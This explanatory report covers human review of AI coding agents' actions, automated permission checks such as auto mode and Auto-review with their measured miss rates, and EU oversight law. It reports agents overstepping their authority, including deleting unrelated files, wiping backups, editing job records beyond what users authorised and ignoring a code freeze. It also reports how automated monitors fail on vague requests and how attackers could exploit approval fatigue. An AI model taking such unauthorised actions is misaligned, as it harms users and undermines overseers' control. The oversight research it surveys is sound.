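The third study was a fairer comparison. Twelve new participants each judged four jobs with the existing display and four with a new one, with the order and the jobs balanced across participants. Half of the answers were wrong. The new display combined the full record with a specification, whose entries linked to highlighted text and screenshots. It marked each requirement with a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that remained unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it.

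The researchers report the results as Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in units of the typical spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. For example, participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took an average of 229.6 seconds with the new display and 270.8 with the old one. The typical spread was 61.7 seconds and the correction was about 0.97, so

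*g* = 0.97 × (229.6 − 270.8) / 61.7 ≈ −0.65.

The minus sign means the new display was faster. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Measure | Existing display | New display | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
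| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

All three estimates are imprecise. The intervals for speed and accuracy include zero, so the new display may have had no effect on either. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero.

The rise in accuracy amounts to two more correct judgements out of 48. Judging by the published averages, both came from participants rejecting fewer correct answers. Participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the new one did not help them catch more errors overall, and those who missed an error were more confident in their judgement. This matters because a reviewer with doubts may look again or ask a colleague.

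Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed. They based the ticks on the agent's own account, so a requirement received a tick even when the agent wrongly reported it as met. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, but in the aquarium job the answer could be wrong even when the arithmetic was correct.

The researchers note that many participants redid the job themselves in the browser, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. People would probably not do this for everyday tasks. In real use, an AI system would also have to write the list of assumptions, and it might omit a guess that it had not identified as a guess.

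A better display helps when users rubber-stamp because the important fact is missing or buried. It can't do much for users who are too tired or unwilling to read it. The main drawback is a more crowded screen, which half of the participants found hard to learn.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Another remedy is to make people form their own view before the AI's answer can shape it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI offered suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong.

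Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others worked under one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which are meant to make people think before they accept an answer. In the first, participants had to choose an ingredient before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their choice. In the second, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion. In the third, they had to click a button to see it.

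When the AI was wrong, people without its help picked the right ingredient 49% of the time. People who saw its explanations immediately were right 8% of the time, and people given a forcing design were right 27% of the time. Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost by using the AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so there is no evidence that committing to an answer works better than waiting.

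Across all the questions, however, people chose the right ingredient about as often with the forcing designs (57%) as without them (56%). Since the AI was right three-quarters of the time, these averages imply that forcing lowered people's accuracy on its correct suggestions from roughly 72% to 67%. People who make up their own minds also reject some good advice, which is worth accepting if a wrong approval could destroy a database and a wrong refusal only wastes a minute.

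Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A company that chose its interface by user satisfaction might therefore remove the feature that helped people catch errors. When participants also had to choose the best replacement, forcing clearly helped only those who enjoy mental effort.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an exploratory analysis of 27 people who answered before seeing an AI's answer. When the two answers differed, people who were more confident in their own had lower odds of adopting the AI's (an odds ratio of 0.58), even after accounting for which answers were correct. Answering first may therefore do little to help users who are unsure, and may entrench the mistakes of those who are confident.

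In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested asking people questions about an AI's plan before they gave their final verdict. The 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, another considered what would happen if a key step failed, a third did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

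People asked about assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and those asked "what if" accepted it most often. Neither group differed reliably from the control group, so the experiment gives little support for adding either question. But participants rated the "what if" question as more helpful.

In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions question instead cut the odds of accurate feedback by more than half compared with no question. But this analysis reverses the order of all four groups from the raw scores, and it makes the flawed tasks look easier than the sound ones, which also contradicts the raw scores. Accidentally coding accurate answers as inaccurate would produce this pattern. If that happened, the question helped. Someone would need to check the data before a designer could rely on either result.

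For AI agents, forming a view before seeing the agent's proposal mainly addresses automation bias. A user who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" could write down the branches they expect it to delete, then compare that list with the agent's. An unexpected deletion on the shared server would stand out. But spending 30 seconds on this for each of 100 prompts would take 50 minutes, so the method is more practical for plans and irreversible actions.

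### Warnings that change appearance

Changing how a warning looks requires much less effort from the user. It addresses habituation, and the app-store experiment by Vance and colleagues is good evidence that it can work for phone permissions. The team took 12 variations from earlier research and kept the four that had best held attention in brain scans. One added a symbol, one turned the background red, and the other two made the warning jiggle or grow.

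Vance and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment by Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón that tested a warning with randomly placed buttons. People ignored that warning less often in risky situations. Moving the buttons makes it harder to approve by clicking in the usual place.

However, changing how a prompt looks adds no information about the request. A red, jiggling prompt to run `python3 setup.py` still does not show what the script does. And if every prompt is designed to stand out, the user cannot tell which ones need attention.

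Reserving a distinctive design for dangerous requests may help more. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance reports experiments in which people who had grown used to ordinary notifications also paid less attention to security warnings that resembled them. Making the warnings look or work differently reduced this effect. A coding agent's request to delete a database should therefore not look like its request to run a test. The designer first needs a reliable way to tell dangerous requests from routine ones.

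Participants in the app-store experiment saw only a few warnings a day, so the results cannot show how long the benefit would last for a developer who answers 100 prompts a day. Such a developer might quickly get used to four variations.

### Planted tests

Harmful requests are easier to miss because they are rare, and one way to counter this is to plant extra ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this with students searching for a letter T among Ls. In the ordinary condition, students saw 250 screens, 10% of which contained a T. In another condition, the researchers mixed in 50 extra screens that each contained a T, which was circled in red after the student answered. This raised the share of screens with a T to 25%, and students found more of the Ts on the original 250.

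The benefit was limited to the kind of letter planted. In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. Those who saw only planted Ts got better at finding Ts but not Os, and the reverse held for those who saw only planted Os. In a third experiment, planted screens raised the detection rate from 68.0% to 75.6% without significantly increasing false alarms. Eye tracking showed that students looked sooner at letters resembling the one planted most often, but did not inspect more letters before giving up.

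A fourth experiment suggested that the tests worked by making targets seem more common, rather than through the feedback. This fits *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of searches for rare targets. It found that people who received feedback on every answer shifted further towards answering that no target was present, perhaps because the feedback confirmed how rare targets were. Telling users after each approval that nothing was wrong could therefore make them less careful.

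Airports already test baggage screeners by inserting stored images of weapons and bombs into X-rays of passengers' bags (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Screeners learn immediately whether they caught the planted item. At many airports under EU rules, those who catch too few must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

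Screeners at the airport studied caught an average of 88% of the planted items, but they may catch a smaller share of real ones. They can raise their scores by learning to spot fakes, which doesn't improve security. When 51 of the screeners rated a sample of 600 test images, they found 34% unrealistic. For example, a gun might appear to pass through another object, or lie on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. They found 65% of the images of loose items in trays unrealistic, but only 8% of the images of bags.

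An agent's harness could similarly display a harmful request, discard it whatever the user answers, and then reveal that it was a test. Discovering a missed test might also make the user more careful for a while, as a visible failure seemed to do in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. But the letter experiments suggest that planted commands to delete the home folder would mostly train people to notice similar commands. To prepare users for a deletion on the wrong server, the tests would have to imitate that mistake convincingly within the user's current job.

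Tests also add prompts. In the third letter experiment, a quarter of the screens were tests, and at that rate a developer with 100 real prompts would answer about 133. Fewer tests would be less tiring but might not make harmful requests seem more common. They would also measure individuals poorly, because someone who catches half of all harmful requests could easily catch anywhere from three to seven in ten tests.

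### Proposals for supporting the reviewer

Mitchell and colleagues propose combining several supports for reviewers. For example, reviewers would record their own judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, and those who miss planted errors would take a break or be retrained. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research into automation and decision-making but do not test the combination on people overseeing agents. The table lists some of their other proposals, with likely drawbacks added.

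| Proposal | Cause of rubber-stamping it addresses | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced breaks, and shifts for long jobs | Fatigue | Delays, and handovers to people who know less about the job |
| Review of related actions as a group | Fatigue, and requests shown without context | Some actions may take effect before the review |
| Questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?" | Automation bias | More interruptions at important moments |
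| Regular practice without AI | Fading skills | Time spent on work the agent could do |
| Rewards for good review in place of output targets | Pressure to approve | Less finished work |
| A reviewer who does not benefit from approval | The user's stake in finishing the task | A second person's time |

Mitchell and colleagues make two further proposals, which they mark as their own: tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, and tracking whether the agent's messages become more confident or easier to skim as the user tires. They suggest the second because developers may use approvals to train agents. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward agents for smooth explanations rather than for sound actions.

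Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the data to judge staff performance. The monitoring could also stop measuring attention once people know about it, because a reviewer whose employer counts requests for more detail can open the details panel without reading it.

Some indirect evidence suggests that breaks help, since participants in the brain-scan experiment partly regained their attention to warnings overnight. But Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so breaks alone may not be enough.

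An independent reviewer does not share the user's reason to approve quickly, but may not know what the user meant. In the case of the user who told an agent to "cancel my job", the reviewer would have to ask which job they meant before judging the agent's request.

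## Asking people less often: boundaries, plan approval and automated checks

Most ways of helping reviewers add time or effort to each decision. Designers can also reduce the number of decisions by limiting what the agent can reach, deciding on routine actions in advance, asking the user to approve a whole plan at once, or letting a second AI system answer in the user's place. All of these methods save attention, but they let different mistakes through.

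### Sandboxes

A sandbox uses the operating system to restrict an agent's commands so that they can change files only in approved folders and connect only to approved servers. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why a sandbox needs both limits. An agent with open network access could leak private login keys, and an agent that could change any file could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

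The limits also apply to any program that a command starts. A user who approves `python3 setup.py` can't see what the script does, but the sandbox stops it from altering files outside the sandbox or contacting an unapproved server.

In October 2025, Anthropic reported that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. The figure doesn't measure how much harm was prevented, and other companies may see a smaller reduction if their work requires more access. The remaining prompts should be more informative, though, because they appear when the agent tries to cross the sandbox's boundary.

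A sandbox does not check the quality of work done inside its boundary, so an agent can still ruin the project's own files. Some tasks, such as cancelling a job on a shared computer cluster, require access beyond that boundary. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because users have to configure each new capability. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox also does not cover the built-in file and web tools, which follow separate permission rules, or some helper programs, which run with the user's full access.

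### Rules that allow or forbid actions

Users can also make some decisions in advance by writing rules. In Claude Code, a rule can allow a class of actions, forbid it, or always require a prompt. Allowing `npm test` would remove two of the three prompts in the auth.ts job.

A deny rule blocks an action even if the user has turned off permission prompts. An instruction in the conversation is weaker, as Jason Lemkin found when Replit's agent ignored a code freeze. Claude Code's automated check treats an instruction such as "don't push" as a reason to block matching actions. However, Anthropic warns that the instruction can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation, and recommends a deny rule for a firm guarantee.

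Rules match the text of a command, which is only a rough guide to its effect. According to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, its code editor, VS Code, runs common read-only commands automatically and requires approval for commands such as `rm`, which deletes files. Microsoft calls this matching "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary", because it can miss parts of a complicated command.

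Many sensible restrictions can't be written as permission rules. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules that developers had written in plain language for Claude Code. An automatic classifier estimated that built-in controls could express 16.6% of them, but human annotators' labels suggested that the true share was much lower. For example, "Never commit secrets" depends on a file's contents, which a permission rule doesn't inspect.

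### Approval only for risky actions

Asking for approval only before costly or irreversible actions would focus people's attention on the decisions that matter most. Magentic-UI, the web agent in Microsoft's display experiments, takes this approach. Its instructions, published in *Magentic-UI* (2025), require approval before the agent sends an email, submits a form or makes a purchase, but not before an ordinary web search. The agent should also ask when it is unsure.

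*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for running scientific computing jobs. The system relies more on file location to decide when its agent needs approval. By default, the agent can edit the user's project files freely but needs approval to write elsewhere in the user's home folder, where a changed settings file could alter the agent's permissions. It also needs approval to submit a job.

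The same action can be harmless or disastrous, depending on the circumstances. For example, the command `git reset --hard` returns a project to its last saved version. It does little if nothing has changed since then, but otherwise it can destroy a day's work. Before such a command runs, Claude Code now looks for unsaved work and passes the result to its automated check. Uploading code can likewise be routine or a serious leak, depending on who can read it at the destination.

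Designers also have to anticipate actions that nobody asked for. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that responded to harmless requests by deleting unrelated files, wiping an old backup of login details or rewriting settings the user never mentioned.

A file's location can also be a poor guide to whether an edit needs a check. Claude Code lets agents edit most files in the project folder without a check, because developers can usually restore an earlier version. Ji and colleagues tested it on projects that kept lists of running jobs and stored data in that folder. When the usual command was unavailable, the agent often edited the lists directly. Fifty-one of these edits went beyond what the user had authorised, and all ran without a check.

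### One decision for a whole plan

Plan approval replaces many small decisions with one larger one. In Claude Code, the user can edit the plan before approving it. By default, the automated check reviews the commands the agent runs while planning, so the user may see no prompts until the plan is ready.

Users reject 39% of plans. But participants in He and colleagues' experiment trusted flawed plans about as often as sound ones, and a sound plan did not guarantee a good result.

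A plan can also omit the detail that makes a step dangerous. If a plan lists only "delete old branches", the reviewer cannot tell whether that includes branches on the shared server. Listing the branches and their locations would make this clear. Plan approval can therefore replace step approval only to the extent that the plan specifies the consequential steps and the agent follows them.

### How an automated check handles one action

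Anthropic's automated check runs in what it calls auto mode. Suppose a user asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches", and the agent proposes a command that would delete branches on the shared server. Anthropic describes the following sequence in its documentation:

1. The harness compares the command with the user's rules. A deny rule blocks it, an allow rule usually lets it run, and an ask rule produces a permission prompt. Auto mode ignores very broad allow rules, such as one that covers every Python command.
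2. If no rule applies, the harness lets the agent read information and edit most files in the project folder. Deleting a branch on the server is neither of these.
3. The harness sends the command to a second AI model, together with the user's messages, the project's written instructions and most of the agent's earlier actions.
4. The second model makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking. If it flags the command, it examines the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.
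5. If the model approves the command, the harness runs it. Otherwise the agent receives a reason for the block and can try a safer approach or ask the user.

Anthropic designed the check to block this deletion because the request was vague and the action irreversible. The user can override many blocks by naming both the action and its target. For example, writing "you can force-push" does not let the agent overwrite a branch's history, because the user has not named the branch.

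The second model does not receive the agent's explanations, so they cannot influence its decision to block an action. It also does not receive the output of the agent's tools, which might contain hostile instructions. Anthropic acknowledges that the second model therefore lacks some relevant information. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the second model cannot check whether the agent found the ID in a list or invented it.

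After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, and users can't change these limits. Auto mode resumes if the user approves the action. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean that the check lacks information about the user's systems. In that case, many of the resulting prompts will be false alarms, and users may learn to dismiss them too. If a script started the agent and nobody is available to answer, the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working.

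When Anthropic tested the check in March 2026, it missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its authority. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For instance, it could treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the branch's history.

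### From option to default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the check in March 2026 as an optional preview for Team customers. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and Team plans. In October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive Claude Code sessions began in auto mode on every plan. Sessions launched by scripts and those under a special configuration for US health data still began in Manual mode.

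With this change, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, according to *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic (Vorwerck, 2026).

OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, for Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works inside a sandbox and asks the user before crossing its boundary. With Auto-review, a second agent answers most of those requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. Codex found a safer alternative in four of the seven rejected cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

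In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review rejected 90.3% of invented overeager actions. That is a better measure of how well it spots danger than its 99% approval rate, which is a poor guide, as is people's 97% approval rate in Claude Code.

Microsoft's VS Code has a comparable setting called Assisted permissions. The three products differ most in how they handle an action the check does not approve.

| | Claude Code, auto mode | Codex, Auto-review | VS Code, Assisted permissions |
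|---|---|---|---|
| What the check reviews | Actions not already settled by rules or exemptions | Requests that would otherwise need a person's approval, mainly to leave the sandbox | Each tool call |
| If it does not approve | The agent tries another way or asks the user | The agent tries another way or asks the user | The user decides |
| After repeated refusals | Permission prompts return after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | The agent's turn ends after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews | The user has already received each request |
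| Default | On for interactive sessions | Off | Off |

The details about Codex come from OpenAI's *Auto-review*. OpenAI lists the user as the default reviewer. Microsoft's design leaves the final decision to a person, so its protection depends on people answering these rarer prompts more carefully than Anthropic's testers answered theirs.

VS Code also has Autopilot, which GitHub (2026) introduced as a public preview in spring 2026. It approves every tool call and automatically answers questions that would otherwise stop the work. If the sandbox is enabled, it still limits Autopilot's terminal commands, but no second model reviews each action before it runs.

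### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic's check caught 89% of dangerous commands in the planted-command experiment and testers caught 13.6%, but the experiment took place in a test environment. For evidence from real work, Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It included only sessions from account holders who had agreed to let it use their data for training and analysis.

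An AI model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured the severity of any harm, from a reversible change to a scratch file (0) through damage such as deleting rows from a live database (7) to irreversible harm across a company (10). The other measured how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm (7 or higher) that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was also higher in manual sessions at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

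These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on how often sessions in each mode get flagged. Suppose people run 100,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 in each mode contain serious harm. If the safety systems flag all 63 in both modes, but flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the rates are 6.3% and 2.4%. The two modes would be equally safe, and the rates would differ only because more harmless sessions were flagged in auto mode. Anthropic does not report the flagging rates or the number of sessions.

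Users may also have chosen different modes for different work. Auto mode was still optional in May and June, and some users avoided it for their riskiest tasks. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that when he works on live systems, he leaves auto mode and verifies each tool call by hand. If many users do this, manual sessions will include more chances to damage a live database, even if those users review carefully. Longer auto mode sessions could have the opposite effect by giving the agent more time to cause harm.

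Harm in a manual session may also have occurred without anyone approving it at a prompt. In Manual mode, a broad rule can let all Python commands run without asking, whereas auto mode ignores that rule. Part of the gap might therefore come from careless rules rather than careless answers to prompts. Ignoring those rules would still be a benefit of auto mode, but users could get the same benefit by deleting them.

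The grading is also uncertain, because the model had to assess what the user had requested and how much damage an action had done, perhaps sometimes without information on whether a database was live or had a backup. Anthropic reports no comparison with human graders. Random errors would usually shrink the difference between the groups, but the model's errors might also differ by mode, for example if it counted a user's approval of a prompt as an explicit request. The comparison between modes is consistent with auto mode being safer in everyday use, but it can't show how much safer.

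### Vague requests

Automated checks also miss harmful actions, especially when a request leaves its limits unstated. Ji and colleagues gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, and 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized went ahead. Of those that the check reviewed, 70% still went ahead. Ji and colleagues caution against comparing these results with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed their tasks to be difficult.

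In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, as well as Qwen Code, on the same tasks. The agents' permission checks approved 54%, 93% and 80% of out-of-scope actions respectively. They also blocked between 10% and 37% of authorised actions, and the researchers found no statistically significant evidence that the checks could distinguish authorised actions from out-of-scope ones.

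In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old files from a series of experiments. The agent proposed deleting another person's files, and the check approved the deletion. The test's answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request did not include that limit. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

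When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules and resubmitted the same actions, the miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the checks blocked fewer authorised actions. Stronger models did not reliably help. When the agents repeated the full tasks with the rules included, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

Much of the problem therefore lies in the request. That supports the simple remedy of stating limits in it, such as "delete only my own files in the development area". Plan approval could also help, because the user could confirm those limits before work starts. But Yang and colleagues took their rules from the answer key, so the rules were complete and correct, whereas real users may forget a limit that matters.

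An attentive user could also refuse the wrong deletion if the prompt showed who owned the files, because the person who asked for the clean-up knows whose files they meant. Neither study tested people on these tasks, so they don't show whether users would notice.

### From approver to observer

Auto mode moves the user from Feng and colleagues' level 4, approver, towards level 5, observer. Besides removing prompts, it encourages Claude to continue without asking clarifying questions, so users have fewer chances to state a limit they had left out.

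By Bainbridge's argument about plant operators, users who seldom judge individual actions may lose track of the work and eventually lose the skill to step in when a manual prompt does appear.

Supporters can reply that clicking "approve" hundreds of times doesn't maintain much skill either, and that users can spend the saved time reviewing plans and results. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, told Vorwerck about opening three or four sessions at once and checking in when needed. One agent ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three proposed code changes for review.

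It is unknown whether people review such work better. Anthropic says auto mode users on its business plans complete about 25% more code changes, which could leave them with more to review and less time for each change. Anthropic's evidence covers harmful actions and output, but not users' understanding or their ability to take over.

### Responsibility and the vendor's role

An automated check also makes responsibility less clear. If it allows a harmful deletion, the user never approved that action, an administrator may have chosen the setting, and the vendor has warned that the check can fail. In Kunsman's view, "ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." This rule works for someone who chose auto mode and understands its limits, but it is harsher on someone who had it on by default.

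Manual approval does not solve this problem, because a reflexive click shows who approved an action but not whether they considered it. A company can assign responsibility more usefully by deciding who writes the rules, who may loosen them and who reviews the finished work.

Anthropic has a conflict of interest. It sells Claude Code, designed the check and published the comparisons that favour it, and longer runs make its newest models more useful to customers. It also commissioned outside tests and disclosed the 17% miss rate. Willison still wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims, and preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. Ji, Yang and their colleagues provide independent evidence about vague requests, but outsiders cannot repeat the flagged-session comparison without Anthropic's records.

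Anthropic advises users to review Claude's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on, rather than rely on the check. In March, it wrote that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" in such cases.

Users can follow this advice without going back to a prompt for every command. An ask rule still produces a permission prompt in auto mode, so a team can require a prompt before each deployment and leave test runs to the automated check. Nuro's engineers forbid the most dangerous commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. An engineering manager at the healthcare company Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people.

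## What laws and proposed rules ask of the human reviewer

For most agents, developers and users decide how much a person reviews. For some uses, such as screening job applicants, European law requires human oversight or limits what a company can do without it.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets detailed requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under *Article 14*, as the European Commission publishes it, the design of such a system must allow people to oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

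- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

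Providers must meet these requirements "as appropriate and proportionate", and the oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. An agent that runs without permission prompts could comply if a trained person can monitor it, stop it and reverse what it does.

Article 14's provision on automation bias requires little, given the evidence. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that neither training nor instructions prevented the bias, so a reviewer can be aware of it and still follow a wrong recommendation. The general requirement that oversight be effective is stronger, but the article doesn't specify how to measure effectiveness.

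For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in camera footage, the EU AI Act requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule for police, border, migration and asylum authorities where applying it would be disproportionate.

### Who is responsible, and from when

The Act divides oversight duties between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The provider builds oversight measures into the system or specifies measures for the deployer to carry out. Under *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that using the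 system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

None of this applies yet. The requirements for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, were due to take effect in August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards were late. It postponed the requirements for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. It did not change the wording of Article 14.

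Systems already in use on those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Developers often update agents' models and tools, so whether an agent stays exempt will depend on which updates count as significant. The regulation also provides for Commission guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, which could give more detail on what effective oversight involves.

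### Agents outside the high-risk rules

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that agents are not a separate legal category. Article 14 covers an agent only if it qualifies as high-risk. Annex III lists eight high-risk areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Even within these areas, the Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks.

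An agent that fixes tests, tidies an inbox or books a flight would therefore normally fall outside Article 14, as would the coding agents in most of the experiments on permission prompts, even when they propose dangerous commands. The Act's definition of a deployer, quoted by the German engineering association VDE, also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities, so someone whose personal shopping agent buys the wrong thing has not broken a duty under the Act to supervise it.

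An agent can become high-risk when its use changes. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that summarises documents until a company connects it to hiring records and uses it to rank applicants. A company that repurposes a general agent in this way can itself take on the provider's duties.

Adding a person to approve the ranking would not avoid the high-risk label. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect the classification, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). Splitting the work between several agents may not avoid the label either, because the draft treats agents that supply data to a decision-making system as part of one combined system, as WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) reports.

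### Token review under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018 and gives human involvement a different legal role. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a loan or rejecting a job application can have such effects, but deleting a branch of a software project does not.

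The three exceptions are when the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Article 22 covers only *solely* automated decisions, so a company might try to avoid it by having an employee click "approve". Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, a company cannot escape the rule by fabricating human involvement, and oversight must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies an automated result without any real influence on it, the decision still counts as solely automated.

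This is close to a legal test for rubber-stamping. If a recruiter rejects 200 applicants without opening their files, Article 22 still applies to those decisions, even if the recruiter's name is on every rejection. A recruiter who opens each file but nearly always agrees with the system is harder to classify, because a high approval rate alone does not settle whether Article 22 applies.

In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. A company therefore can't assume that Article 22 doesn't apply just because a person at another firm makes the final decision.

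### Can reviewers do what the rules require?

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and argued that they rest on an untested assumption that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes. The evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably. The requirement also does harm, because an agency can adopt a flawed or controversial system more easily when a person nominally has the last word, and the agency and the vendor can blame that person if something goes wrong.

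Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the system only after approval.

Mitchell and colleagues apply a similar criticism to agents. They observe that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but include little about whether people can realistically do it at each decision point.

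The experiments with agents support Green's demand for evidence more than they support the claim that people can't oversee AI. Anthropic's testers missed most of the planted commands, but most programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed the billing error. Performance varies so much between tasks that an institution can't know how well its reviewers will do without testing them on the task in question. Green's second stage is harder to apply to a private company buying a coding agent, because the company has no public approval process. A regulator or an independent auditor would have to give the approval instead.

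Defenders of human oversight can reply that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. A named official can be made to explain a decision and answer for it. A person refused a benefit can present facts that the system never considered, and someone with the power to change the result can listen. In the Cigna case, the refusal stood until an outside reviewer overturned it. An operator who could never find a subtle error in an agent's code may still notice the agent deleting the wrong files and shut it down.

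These are good reasons to give people power over a system, but they don't require someone to approve every action in advance. Appeals happen after a decision, and a stop button is useful only if someone is watching and the button works. It is also unfair to hold people accountable for signing off on a decision they had no time or information to judge. The reply justifies keeping people in charge, but it doesn't answer Green's objection to counting their approval as a safeguard before anyone has tested whether it works.

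### Approval fatigue in the Singapore Consensus

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a research agenda, not a law, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents acknowledges that people cannot approve every action when agents carry out long chains of them. It warns that approval fatigue stops confirmation prompts from providing the intended check. It also cites Google DeepMind's warning that attackers could induce this fatigue, or write harmless-looking summaries to exploit automation bias.

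The companion report recommends that people make decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, sensitivity and reversibility. Between those points, they could monitor the agent, review actions in batches or use another AI system to help. Developers could relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable.

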